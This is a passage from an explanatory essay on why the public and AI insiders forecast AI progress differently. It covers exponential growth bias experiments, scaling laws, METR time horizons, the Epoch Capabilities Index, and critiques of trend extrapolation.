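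Using AI more doesn't seem to correct these ideas. In the Searchlight poll, 27% of regular users knew how chatbots produce answers, about the same as everyone else. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a larger survey from July 2026, in which 5,154 US adults judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. The average score was 48%, roughly what guessing would produce. Daily users scored 49%, although 82% of them said they understood the basics. Even knowing how chatbots work might not help much, because a person can know that a chatbot predicts words without knowing whether it will get their tax return right.

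Bad experiences with weak or outdated products can explain why someone thinks AI compares poorly with people, but not why they make the comparison in the first place. *Bimodal AI Beliefs*, a forum post, argues that opinion gradually splits because occasional users run into errors and give up, while frequent users learn to write better prompts and become more forgiving. The post offers no data, though its claim about occasional users fits what Dietvorst and colleagues found.

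They may, however, explain why people's opinions go out of date. An adult's abilities change slowly, so our impression of a colleague usually stays accurate for years. Someone who saw a chatbot miscount the letters in a word in 2023 may rely on that impression for just as long, even though the company has replaced the model several times since. The experiments above did not test this explanation, but if it is right, treating AI like a person makes people less likely to notice how fast it is changing.

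People who worry about losing their jobs to a machine have an obvious reason to compare themselves with it. Dietvorst and colleagues found a hint that this worry also affects how people judge the machine. Participants were more likely to bet on a statistical model when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts than when it was their own. The researchers suggest that aversion to algorithms may be stronger among people whom an algorithm might replace. But the comparison spans two separate studies, and participants stood to lose only a small bonus. They may instead have been overconfident about their own forecasts.

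### The case for comparing AI with people

Anyone deciding whether to use AI for a task needs to know how well a person would do it. In the delegation experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, the AI solved 66% of the easy problems and 66% of the hard ones, while people solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones. People should therefore do the easy problems and the AI the hard ones. Neither the AI's scores alone nor a chart of how fast it had improved would show this.

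The participants who chose badly had also compared the AI with people. They mistakenly assumed that whichever did better on one set of problems must do better on the other. They could have avoided this mistake by comparing the two separately for each kind of task. People already do this with calculators, as Anthis and colleagues observe. A calculator's inability to hold a conversation doesn't make people trust it less, because they know what it is good for.

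When people who know a job well compare AI with humans, they can also correct conclusions drawn from a misleading trend. Narayanan argues in his discussion with Mitchell that AI researchers often choose a test that captures a tiny part of a profession, watch scores on it rise and conclude that AI will soon take over the whole job. A lawyer is more likely to notice the parts of legal work that the test leaves out. But lawyers have an interest in believing that their work is hard to automate, and they can't tell from knowing the work which of those parts AI will learn next.

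A law firm deciding whether to let AI draft a contract tomorrow can rely on how well AI and the firm's lawyers draft contracts today. But a student deciding whether to start a law degree needs some idea of how fast AI is improving, to estimate how it will compare with lawyers in several years.

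## Do people underestimate fast growth?

A popular explanation for the public's caution about AI is that people can't grasp exponential growth. A student deciding whether to start a law degree, for example, could know exactly how fast AI has improved and still misjudge where it is heading. Psychologists have shown that errors in judging exponential growth are common and often very large, but few of their experiments involved AI.

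### How a straight-line guess falls behind

Suppose 974 people have an infectious disease and the number grows by 26% a day. A quantity that starts at *N* and grows by a fraction *r* each day reaches

*N*(1 + *r*)^*t*

after *t* days. Someone who works out the first day's increase, about 253 people, and adds it again every day gets *N*(1 + *rt*) instead.

| Day | Straight-line guess | Growth of 26% a day |
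|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,227 | 1,227 |
| 10 | 3,506 | 9,823 |
| 20 | 6,039 | 99,076 |
| 30 | 8,571 | 999,253 |

The two forecasts agree after one day, but after a month the second is more than a hundred times the first, because the first is a straight line that leaves out the people whom the newly infected go on to infect.

Kucharski gives the example of a drop of water that doubles in size every minute. It would fill Wembley Stadium in 46 minutes, but after 39 minutes the stadium would still be less than 1% full. He thinks people expect straight-line growth partly because much of daily life works that way. For example, running a bath for twice as long uses twice as much water. The habit may be learned, since young American children tend to space numbers on a line by their ratios and start spacing them evenly only after a year or two of school.

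### What people get wrong

In 1975, the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index for five successive years (3, 7, 20, 55 and 148) and asked what it would be five years later. The index grows about 2.7-fold a year, so at that rate it would reach roughly 22,000. Nine in ten participants estimated less than half of that.

In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, Wagenaar and Han Timmers report that people continue a series at a steady rate, but with an exponent that is only a fraction *β* of the true one. *β* was typically below 0.2. With a *β* of 0.2, people would forecast that the pollution index grows by 22% a year instead of 172% and reaches only about 400. Showing people more of the series didn't improve their forecasts.

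*Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* reports that people made much smaller errors when the numbers were inverted, so that they extended a falling series instead of a rising one. About a quarter of those who saw numbers rather than graphs gave the correct answer. People might likewise judge AI progress better from the falling price of a task than from the rising number of tasks a dollar buys, though the experiment didn't test this.

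Economists later found the mistake in household finance. In *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, Stango and Zinman (2009) define exponential growth bias as the tendency to intuitively treat exponential growth as linear. They found that more biased households borrowed more and saved less than otherwise similar ones. In a related paper, *Fuzzy Math and Red Ink*, they report that a typical consumer shown the repayments on a loan with a 50% annual interest rate underestimates the rate by about 30 percentage points.

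Loans are an imperfect test of whether people understand growth, though. A shop that lends $1,000 for furniture and takes 12 monthly payments of $100 seems to charge 20%. The annual rate is about 35%, mainly because the customer owes the full $1,000 only at the start. People who overlook that may still understand compounding well. *Exponential Growth Bias and Financial Literacy* also found that, in a representative sample of Swedish adults, the bias was stronger among people who knew less about finance, which could explain some of the link with borrowing. Savings are a more direct test, and in *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (2011), most participants expected savings to grow in a straight line over 40 years.

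During the coronavirus pandemic, researchers could study how people underestimate fast growth while it was happening. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) asked people how many cases there had been on each of the previous five days, from 17 to 21 March. The average guesses rose in almost a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and understated the growth by 45.7%.

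Those participants were recalling a week they had just lived through. People can evidently flatten a trend in memory before they try to project it. Someone who followed AI only through the news might likewise remember its progress as steadier than it was.

### Percentages and doubling times

People's forecasts of growth depend heavily on how the growth is described to them. *Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021) reports an experiment conducted on 25 and 26 March 2020 with 227 people, nearly all students at Swiss universities. Each participant read about a country with 974 cases of a disease and predicted the number after 30 days without using a calculator. A randomly chosen half saw the growth as a daily percentage, and the other half saw it as a doubling time. Participants also estimated how many cases the country would avoid by slowing the disease from a faster growth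 rate to a slower one.

The table gives the median answers, with the share of students who guessed too low in brackets.

| Question | Correct answer | Students told the percentage | Students told the doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases at 9% a day, or doubling every 8 days | about 13,000 | 5,000 (65%) | 15,000 (41%) |
| Cases at 26% a day, or doubling every 3 days | about 1,000,000 | 15,000 (90%) | 256,000 (67%) |
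| Cases avoided by slowing the growth | about 985,000 | 8,600 (94%) | 82,000 (87%) |

At the faster rate, cases double ten times in the month. The median answer implied about four doublings among students who saw the rate as a percentage, and about eight among those who saw it as a doubling time. The first group's median of 15,000 is far too low, but nearly twice the 8,571 that a straight-line projection gives. So people can badly underestimate exponential growth without extrapolating in a straight line.

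The same error looks smaller when expressed as a date, which is what surveys about human-level AI usually ask for. The median student in the percentage group expected the epidemic to take 30 days to pass 15,000 cases, when it would take 12. If a measure of AI doubled every year, the same mistake would mean expecting it to take ten years to reach a level it would reach in four. That is still a serious error, but it is much less dramatic than being wrong by a factor of 67.

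Students did worst when they had to judge the effect of a change in the growth rate. Most of those whose answer didn't match the difference between their two forecasts gave a smaller number. Similarly, people may accept a METR report that AI development at Anthropic is going about twice as fast as before and still greatly underestimate how much difference that would make over several years.

### Does education remove the bias?

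Schonger and Sele's students were well educated, although the researchers had excluded those taking science and mathematics degrees. When the researchers asked how other participants had answered the faster-growth question, 83% of the percentage group and 91% of the doubling-time group said the others had answered too low, even though most of them had made the same mistake themselves.

Specific knowledge seems to help more than general education or awareness. *In Equations We Trust?* found that people who knew the formula for compound interest gave less biased answers, even without a calculator. Calculators sometimes made answers worse, because some people typed in the wrong sum and accepted an absurd result. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Exponential-growth bias and overconfidence* (Levy and Tasoff, 2017), people overestimated their ability to answer such questions, both on their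 own and with a spreadsheet, so those who most need help may not look for it.

Insiders have an advantage in judging fast growth because they often see AI progress on logarithmic charts. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 people each made predictions from 20 graphs during the pandemic. They underestimated growth most on ordinary charts of an epidemic that was already well advanced, and predicted much more accurately from logarithmic ones.

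Logarithmic charts can lead people to overestimate growth instead. *Is my visualization better than yours?* found that people misread values on these charts and, on one question, overestimated future growth, while people shown an ordinary chart underestimated it. An engineer and a newspaper reader could therefore make opposite mistakes about the same figures if they saw them on different charts. None of these experiments tested AI specialists, who have far more practice with logarithmic charts.

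### When it makes sense to expect a slowdown

In Wagenaar and Sagaria's experiment, about 22,000 was the correct answer only if pollution kept growing at the same extraordinary rate for another five years. A participant who expected the government to close some factories before then had a good reason to give a lower number. Schonger and Sele's question stated the daily growth rate as a fact, so a low answer was more clearly a mistake.

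People tend to forecast less change than a trend implies, a habit psychologists call trend damping. One explanation is that they start from the latest figure and don't move far enough from it. *Trend Damping* (Harvey and Reimers, 2013) tested this by showing people a graph of 50 past figures, such as a company's sales, and asking them to mark the next eight.

People's forecasts fell below the trend line when the trend was steep. But when it was shallow or already levelling off, they tended to forecast too much growth, so staying too close to the latest figure can't be their only mistake. People also gave higher forecasts for the same series if the other series they had seen were steeper.

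The researchers then gave 1,265 people just one series each, so that no one could compare it with others. People still made forecasts that were too low for steep trends and too high for flattening ones. Harvey and Reimers concluded that people already have a sense of how trends usually behave and adjust what they see towards it.

They argue that this is sensible because most growth eventually runs short of something. Animals run out of food, and a new product runs out of people who haven't bought it. A standard description is logistic growth, in which the growth rate at any moment is

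*r*(1 − *N*/*K*)

where *N* is the current size and *K* is the largest size that conditions allow. When *N* is 1% of *K*, growth continues at 99% of its original rate and looks exponential. By the time *N* reaches half of *K*, the rate has halved.

Harvey and Reimers also cite forecasting competitions, in which statisticians test their methods on real data. In one with 1,001 time series, reducing the trend made longer-range forecasts more accurate, and the same was true in a later competition with 3,003. So a person who expects rapid growth to slow down is following a rule that works well on average.

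The rule that trends slow down holds only on average, however. Anyone who had applied it to computer chips in 1975 would have underestimated their progress for decades. The competitions show that expecting a slowdown is reasonable when you know little about what is driving a trend, but they don't show how soon AI progress will slow, if it does.

Experience also affects how much people underestimate a trend. Harvey and Reimers describe a 1983 study in which the psychologist Gideon Keren showed Canadians and Israelis four years of rapidly rising food prices. Both groups made forecasts below the trend, but the Israelis, who had lived with higher inflation, came much closer to it. AI company staff may resemble the Israelis, after years of watching new models replace old ones. Members of the public may draw more on their experience with cars and kitchen appliances, which improve slowly. We can't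 tell from these backgrounds which group's sense of a normal trend suits AI better.

### How far does this carry over to AI?

People seem to take some account of trends. According to *Forecasting forecasts*, earlier research found that people expect a rising series to keep rising, but less steeply. The public's answers in Anthropic's survey show a similar pattern, rising between today and 2027 but by much less than the staff's.

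The resemblance is weak evidence of a common cause, because the laboratory participants saw figures, whereas most of the public has probably never seen a chart of AI progress. The laboratory questions also usually had one correct answer, while nobody knows the correct answer for AI in 2030. Progress could slow if developers run short of money or data, or speed up if AI does more of the research.

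Exponential growth bias also matters less for benchmark scores, which can't pass 100%, than for quantities without a ceiling, such as computing power. Someone who forecasts computing power still has to work out what more of it would let AI do.

The timing of the disagreement also fits this explanation poorly. Straight-line and exponential forecasts barely differ at first, yet Anthropic's staff and the public already disagreed widely about 2027. Underestimating exponential growth could explain a gap that large only if people were thinking of something that would double several times before the end of that year. It also can't explain why US adults in 2018 expected human-level AI so much earlier than researchers did.

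Researchers seem to have run few experiments that give people a forecast about AI and measure whether it changes their minds. In one, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 US adults in March 2024, according to ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears*. They randomly assigned people either to a control group or to read that "transformative AI" would lead to job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060.

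UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that reading about any of these timelines made people more concerned about unemployment caused by technology. But the earlier dates generally caused no more concern than the later ones, and the timelines didn't change support for a universal basic income, job retraining or limits on automation. The university's press release, *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, describes a slight increase in anxiety with shorter timelines, but no meaningful change in when people expected job losses.

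The timing result is the most relevant here, because a date requires no arithmetic. If people expected job losses to come late only because they couldn't calculate exponential growth, telling them the answer should have made them expect losses sooner. They may instead have doubted the forecast, or believed it but thought employers would be slow to act. The experiment doesn't show how people would respond to the trend itself, because participants saw a forecast without the figures behind it.

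In the coronavirus research, by contrast, Lammers and colleagues found that correcting people's misperceptions of how fast cases were growing increased their support for social distancing. People could check the case numbers within days, and distancing was an obvious response. An AI timeline is much harder to check, and people who accept it can still disagree about whether a basic income or retraining would help.

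### An experiment that could settle it

A better test would use a measure of AI that has doubled several times and that researchers will update within a year. They would randomly assign members of the public to see the latest figure alone, the past figures with the percentage growth, or the past figures with the doubling time. They would do the same with AI company staff.

Everyone would then say what the next figure would be if growth continued at the same rate, and what they actually expected it to be. The first question tests arithmetic, since it has a correct answer for anyone who has seen the past figures. The second tests judgement, and the researchers would pay people according to how accurate their predictions were. A fourth group could answer the same questions about identical numbers described as subscribers to a website, to show whether people treat AI differently from other things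 that grow.

If the public mainly lacks information, people who see the past figures should expect much more progress than those who see only the latest one. If the problem is arithmetic, people who see the percentage should do badly on the first question, while those who see the doubling time should do better and therefore expect more progress. People who get the first question right and still expect a figure below the trend understand exponential growth but doubt that it will last. Staff might expect a figure above the trend because they think progress is about to speed up.

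## How do insiders project AI progress from trends?

A forecaster who extrapolates AI progress first chooses something to measure. They record it for each leading model, plot the values against the models' release dates on a logarithmic scale, fit a straight line and extend it to a future date. Then they estimate how far off the result could be.

They can check the method by backtesting, which means fitting the line only to older models and seeing how well it predicts newer ones. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tested six methods this way. Some predicted a test score directly from a model's release date or the computing power used to train it. Others first predicted a general measure of ability, such as an Elo rating (a score based on head-to-head contests, as in chess), and converted that into a test score.

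A useful measure has to rise steadily enough to fit a line and reflect something people care about. Measures that do both are hard to find, because the smoothest trends in AI tend to be the furthest from real work.

### Scaling laws

The smoothest trend of all concerns how well a language model predicts text. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, and colleagues at OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University trained models of many sizes and recorded each one's loss. Loss is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the word that actually comes next. They found that it falls with computing power *C* roughly in proportion to

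*C*^−0.05

so ten times the computing power reduces the loss by about 11%. The pattern held over several orders of magnitude, which allowed developers to train small models and estimate how well a much larger one would predict text before they paid for it.

Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a more detailed formula in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

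loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^0.34 + *B*/*D*^0.28

Here *N* is the size of the model, *D* is the amount of text it learns from, and *A* and *B* are constants. *E* is the loss that would remain however large *N* and *D* became, so the straight line must eventually bend. Kaplan's team had advised developers to use most of any extra computing power for larger models. Hoffmann's team found that size and text should grow in equal proportion, and showed it by training a model called Chinchilla. Chinchilla was a quarter of the size of DeepMind's earlier model Gopher and learned from more than four times as much text, and it beat Gopher with the same computing power. Developers who followed the Kaplan team's advice had wasted a lot of money, even though that advice was also based on a smooth trend.

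Loss has since become a poor guide to what a model can do. Kaplan himself argued this on 4 December 2026, in reply to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to use loss as a speed limit for the industry. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* lists the losses of four OpenAI models and their scores on Anthropic's broad index of ability.

| Model | Loss from initial training | Ability index |
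|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models predict text almost equally well, yet their ability scores differ by 22 points. GPT-4.5 predicts text best but scores well below o3. The difference in scores comes largely from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success. Someone who extended the loss curve in 2024 could have predicted loss correctly and still missed most of the progress.

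### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is closer to what people want to know, because it describes the tasks a model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has an AI agent attempt each task six times and fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

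chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*T*/*H*)^*k*)

where *T* is the time a person needs, *k* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and *H* is the time horizon. When *T* equals *H*, the chance is 50%.

For example, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those figures imply a *k* of about 0.6 and a chance of just over 70% of completing a one-hour task. The horizons don't measure how long the AI works, since agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people do.

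The curve also hides a lot of variation among tasks of similar length. METR found that on tasks that take people 1.5 to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The 50% horizons below come from *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), except the last, which METR added in May 2026.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
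|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |

Between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6, the horizon grew 180-fold in 35 months, or one doubling every 4.7 months. METR's own estimates use many more models. In January 2026, just after enlarging its set of tasks, METR put the doubling time at 196.5 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. With the old set, the figure since 2023 had been 165 days, with a margin of error from 129 to 211, so the choice of tasks alone can noticeably change the estimated doubling time.

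By November 2026, leading models could probably complete tasks well over 16 hours long. Naam cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, that the best available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd inferred this from a broader index of ability because METR's tasks were no longer hard enough to measure it directly.

### From an hour's work to a month's

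If a horizon starts at *H*₀ and doubles every *d* months, it reaches a length *H* after

*d* × log₂(*H*/*H*₀)

months. A working month is about 167 hours. To get there from a one-hour horizon takes log₂ 167, or about 7.4 doublings. The first two rows of the table assume a constant doubling time, and the last two let it change.

| Doubling time | Months to go from 1 hour to 167 hours |
|---|---|
| 7 months throughout | 52 |
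| 4 months throughout | 30 |
| 4 months at first, then 10% shorter each time | 22 |
| 4 months at first, then 10% longer each time | 41 |

Doubling times of seven months and four months are both reasonable readings of METR's data, depending on how far back the trend line starts, and they give dates almost two years apart. In the third row, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings would fit into 40 months. A forecaster who uses a faster-than-exponential curve like this must expect it to break down at some point, even if it describes the next year well.

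The same formula can be applied from a more recent starting point, 16 hours in April 2026. Reaching 167 hours from there takes 3.4 doublings, which would happen by spring 2028 if each doubling takes seven months, or by around June 2027 if each takes four. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* also projects month-long tasks by mid-2027.

Errors in the starting value change a trend forecast fairly little. Metavert's range for Mythos Preview, 8.5 to 55 hours, spans 2.7 doublings, or 11 months if each doubling takes four months. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% would have delayed Opus 4.5 by about 14 months on the same assumption. If growth is exponential, even a tenfold error in estimating current ability moves the forecast by only about 13 months. People who trust the trend can therefore accept many criticisms of the measurements and hardly change their forecasts.

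### A trend made of human comparisons

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a human professional, so every point on its chart compares an AI with a person, and the trend line shows how that comparison changes over time. This is a serious problem for any account in which the public compares AI with people and insiders do something else.

The result also depends on which people METR hires. Most of its testers attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and they have about five years of relevant experience on average. But they start each task without knowing the project, so METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours for a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the code might need far less time. Naam cites estimates that a specialist could be up to ten times faster.

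*Against the METR graph* (Witkin) goes further, objecting that the sample of testers was very small and came disproportionately from the researchers' own circles. A biased sample could badly distort the estimated time horizons. But if it made every task look twice as long as it should, every horizon would double and the doubling time would stay the same. The slope of the trend is wrong only if the bias is larger for long tasks than for short ones. That is quite possible, since few people attempt the long tasks and METR sometimes has to use an expert's guess instead of a measured time.

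### Combining many tests into one index

A forecaster who wants a measure that covers more than software can combine many benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) describes how, and is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index published by the research organisation Epoch AI. Developers rarely test old and new models on the same benchmarks, which makes their scores hard to compare. Examiners have a similar problem when one class takes an easy exam and another takes a hard one. If enough students take both, the examiners can work out how much harder the second exam is and put everyone on a single scale.

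The index applies the same statistical technique, called item response theory, to AI. It models each score as

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The researchers choose the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best reproduce all the known scores. As the guide *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, a model doesn't need to have taken every test, and Anthropic can add its own internal tests to make a version for its models.

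The index's units are arbitrary, so a score means nothing by itself. Epoch AI reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored 154, with a margin of error from about 152 to 158. Naam mentions a rule of thumb that about five points on the index have corresponded to one doubling of the time horizon at 80% success. A steady rise of 15 points a year would therefore mean three doublings of the horizon a year. So linear growth in the index can accompany exponential growth in the length of tasks.

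Ho and colleagues also estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year, so the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability halves every 4.6 months.

An index that averages many tests is less likely to jump because of one odd result. But averaging won't remove a bias that most of the tests share, such as a bias toward tasks with clear right answers.

### Tests that run out

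METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. According to Metavert, only five of its 228 tasks take people that long, so once a model can do most of them, few tasks remain to measure its limit. Lee notes that the margin of error for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and says the apparent sudden acceleration in its score could have been a statistical artefact.

Other tests also stop being useful. Sarma and colleagues write that models often reach the ceiling on leading benchmarks within two years of release, and that some questions leak into models' training text. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test of reproducing research results on which AI went from about 20% success in 2024 to the ceiling in 15 months. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models were also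 getting harder to measure.

Marcus disputes the claim that Mythos Preview "broke" METR's chart. He argues that the model had run out of tasks only at a 50% success rate, and that there was plenty of room left at 80% or 95%. He considers reliability the main problem with today's AI, and a chart based on 50% success doesn't address it. METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few faulty ones could ruin the result. It expects the trend at high reliability to be similar, because the 50% and 80% trends have been similar to each other. That expectation is itself an extrapolation, and the users who most need reliability would be unwise to depend on it.

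Competition may also distort the scores. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have competed to beat each other's time horizons. A company that trains its models on tasks similar to those in the test can raise their scores more than their usefulness.

### When the slope changes

Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. Growth in METR's time horizons also sped up, by about 40% from October 2024. Both changes came roughly when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and began to rely more on reinforcement learning.

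A forecaster who had fitted one line to all the earlier data would have underestimated later progress. But starting the line in 2024 leaves fewer models to fit, which makes the slope less certain, and forecasters may be tempted to choose whichever starting date supports their view. Going from 16 hours to a working month would take about 22 months at METR's doubling time of 196.5 days, and about 10 months at its doubling time of 89 days.

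Statisticians reduce this temptation by testing rival curves on data that they held back. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did this for four measures of ability, comparing a steady trend with several alternatives, including one that speeds up without limit. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four. This establishes that progress had sped up by April 2026, but not that it would speed up again. That spring, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* concluded that a further acceleration might be under way at Anthropic, but that it was too early to tell.

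The forum post *METR Time Horizons* argues that if the horizon had really been doubling every three and a half months, one of three things would have to be true: AI can reach the ceiling of these benchmarks without becoming generally capable, the pace slows a great deal in 2026 or 2027, or human-level AI arrives in the late 2020s. Someone who rejects the last possibility has to accept one of the other two, and each can be checked.

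Growth could also level off. METR says it prefers an exponential curve to a logistic one because it has seen no sign of a slowdown, and because tiny differences in early data can give a logistic fit very different ceilings. If the horizon were one hour, it would be growing at 99% of its original rate with a ceiling of 100 hours, and at 99.99% with a ceiling of 10,000 hours. No measurement of AI is precise enough to tell those apart. The exponential curve's good fit is therefore evidence that a slowdown has not begun, but it provides very little evidence about when one will begin.

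### From test scores to real work

METR lists several ways in which its tasks are easier than real ones. A computer can mark all of them, none involves working with or against other agents, few require using a limited resource sparingly, and very few carry a severe penalty for a mistake. Witkin, who quotes the list, thinks the tasks are so artificial that the chart shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace office workers. In follow-up work that partly supports him, METR found that AI succeeds substantially less often when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. But METR also found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at very different levels.

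Data from inside AI companies now give a more direct comparison. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Google each published how often their models succeeded at tasks their staff gave them. Naam calculates from these figures that AI reached 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is higher than the one the company reported because Naam allowed for instructions that were ambiguous or impossible to follow. The task lengths projected from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

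A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If it stayed constant, real work would trail the benchmark trend by about 20 months, a modest correction to an insider's forecast. Naam's finding that the gap is growing is more damaging. OpenAI's real-world horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied, which would mean the forecasts overstate the growth rate as well as the level.

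Four months is barely long enough for one doubling at the recent pace, so this finding needs more data. Staff may also give models vaguer and harder work as the models improve, which would hold down the measured success rate even as ability rose. Still, these records come from actual work at companies that know how to use AI, so forecasters should give them considerable weight.

METR has also tried measuring useful work by an AI's expenditure horizon, the budget below which the AI gets more improvement for the money than a person would. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a July 2026 trial using a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, and METR estimated that each further 1% cost about $2,500 in human labour. Six AI models each had up to $10,000 to spend. GPT-5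 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The estimated expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. Although these models could pass long programming tests, they were worth paying for only on small research budgets, in a contest where people had already found the easy improvements.

### Fast progress over an unknown distance

Steve Newman, the author of Second Thoughts, accepts how fast AI is progressing but doubts that anyone knows how far it still has to go. In 2024 he listed tasks that nobody could hand to an AI, including managing a class of eight-year-olds, plotting a novel tightly and sorting out a team that was performing badly. No benchmark covered them, because AI could not yet attempt them. One reader objected that the problem with several of these tasks was access, and that an AI with a team's emails and messages might diagnose the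 team's problems quite well.

Newman's best evidence is that the biggest advance in AI reasoning in the 20 months before he wrote, OpenAI's o1, came from a new training method, not from greater scale. He expected further breakthroughs to be necessary, and thought researchers might not see which ones until they reached the limits of current methods. In Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, he praised METR for finding a measure that could include both GPT-2 and models that write complex programs. But he thought readers were wrong to take it as confirmation that AI would replace most remote workers within five years. He noted that by 2018 language models had beaten people on a reading comprehension test but were still useless for most tasks.

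If models only need to handle longer tasks, Newman's objection matters little, because at four months per doubling they would reach tasks ten times as long in another 13 months. The objection is much stronger if models lack abilities that METR's scale doesn't measure. A model could complete a month-long programming project and still be unable to keep order in a classroom, and METR's chart would not show that inability.

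Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to a different step. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they separate the invention of AI methods, the development of products that use them, and the adoption of those products by people and firms. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can move, and trend lines mostly measure the first. They expect large economic effects to take decades, as they did with electricity. They call AI "normal" in that sense, without denying that it could matter as much as electricity did.

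Slow adoption is a good reason not to use METR's chart to predict when AI will transform the economy. It is a weaker objection to the insiders' more specific prediction that AI will speed up AI research, because that requires adoption at only a few companies whose staff are eager to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the idea of a sudden takeoff, but slow adoption by hospitals and law firms can't be the reason.

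Julian Schrittwieser, an Anthropic researcher who earlier worked on DeepMind's game-playing systems, argued for extrapolation in *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again* (September 2025). Some commentators had seen a chatbot make mistakes and declared that progress had stalled. He compared them to people who dismissed the coronavirus in early 2020 while cases were still few. To answer the complaint that METR tests only software, he also cited GDPval, an OpenAI test of tasks from 44 occupations. In it, professionals compare AI's work with an experienced colleague's without knowing which is which, and the best model nearly matched the colleagues. Extending both trends, he predicted that AI would manage eight-hour tasks by mid-2026 and match experts in many industries before the end of that year.

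METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February 2026, earlier than he had predicted. But that success was measured on METR's own scale, so it doesn't address Newman's or Naam's objections. GDPval addresses Newman's better because it covers many more kinds of work, though it still gives the AI a defined task with the necessary files. The comparison with the coronavirus is weaker, because an epidemic grows as each infected person infects others, so a forecaster in early 2020 knew what was driving the curve.

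### What is driving the trend in late 2026?

Whether a trend will last depends on what produces it, and the companies' latest figures conflict. METR estimated in its November assessment that Anthropic's version of the capability index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that METR was confident the cause was not faster growth in the computing power used for training. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI itself, but called this judgement substantially uncertain.

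Other reasonable ways of analysing the same data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. The result also depends on models that outsiders can't test. Mowshowitz acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. METR says much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

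The Indian Express reports that staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, but the models were improving only about twice as fast. People may overestimate how much AI helps them. Research also involves waiting for experiments to run, and faster programming doesn't shorten that wait.

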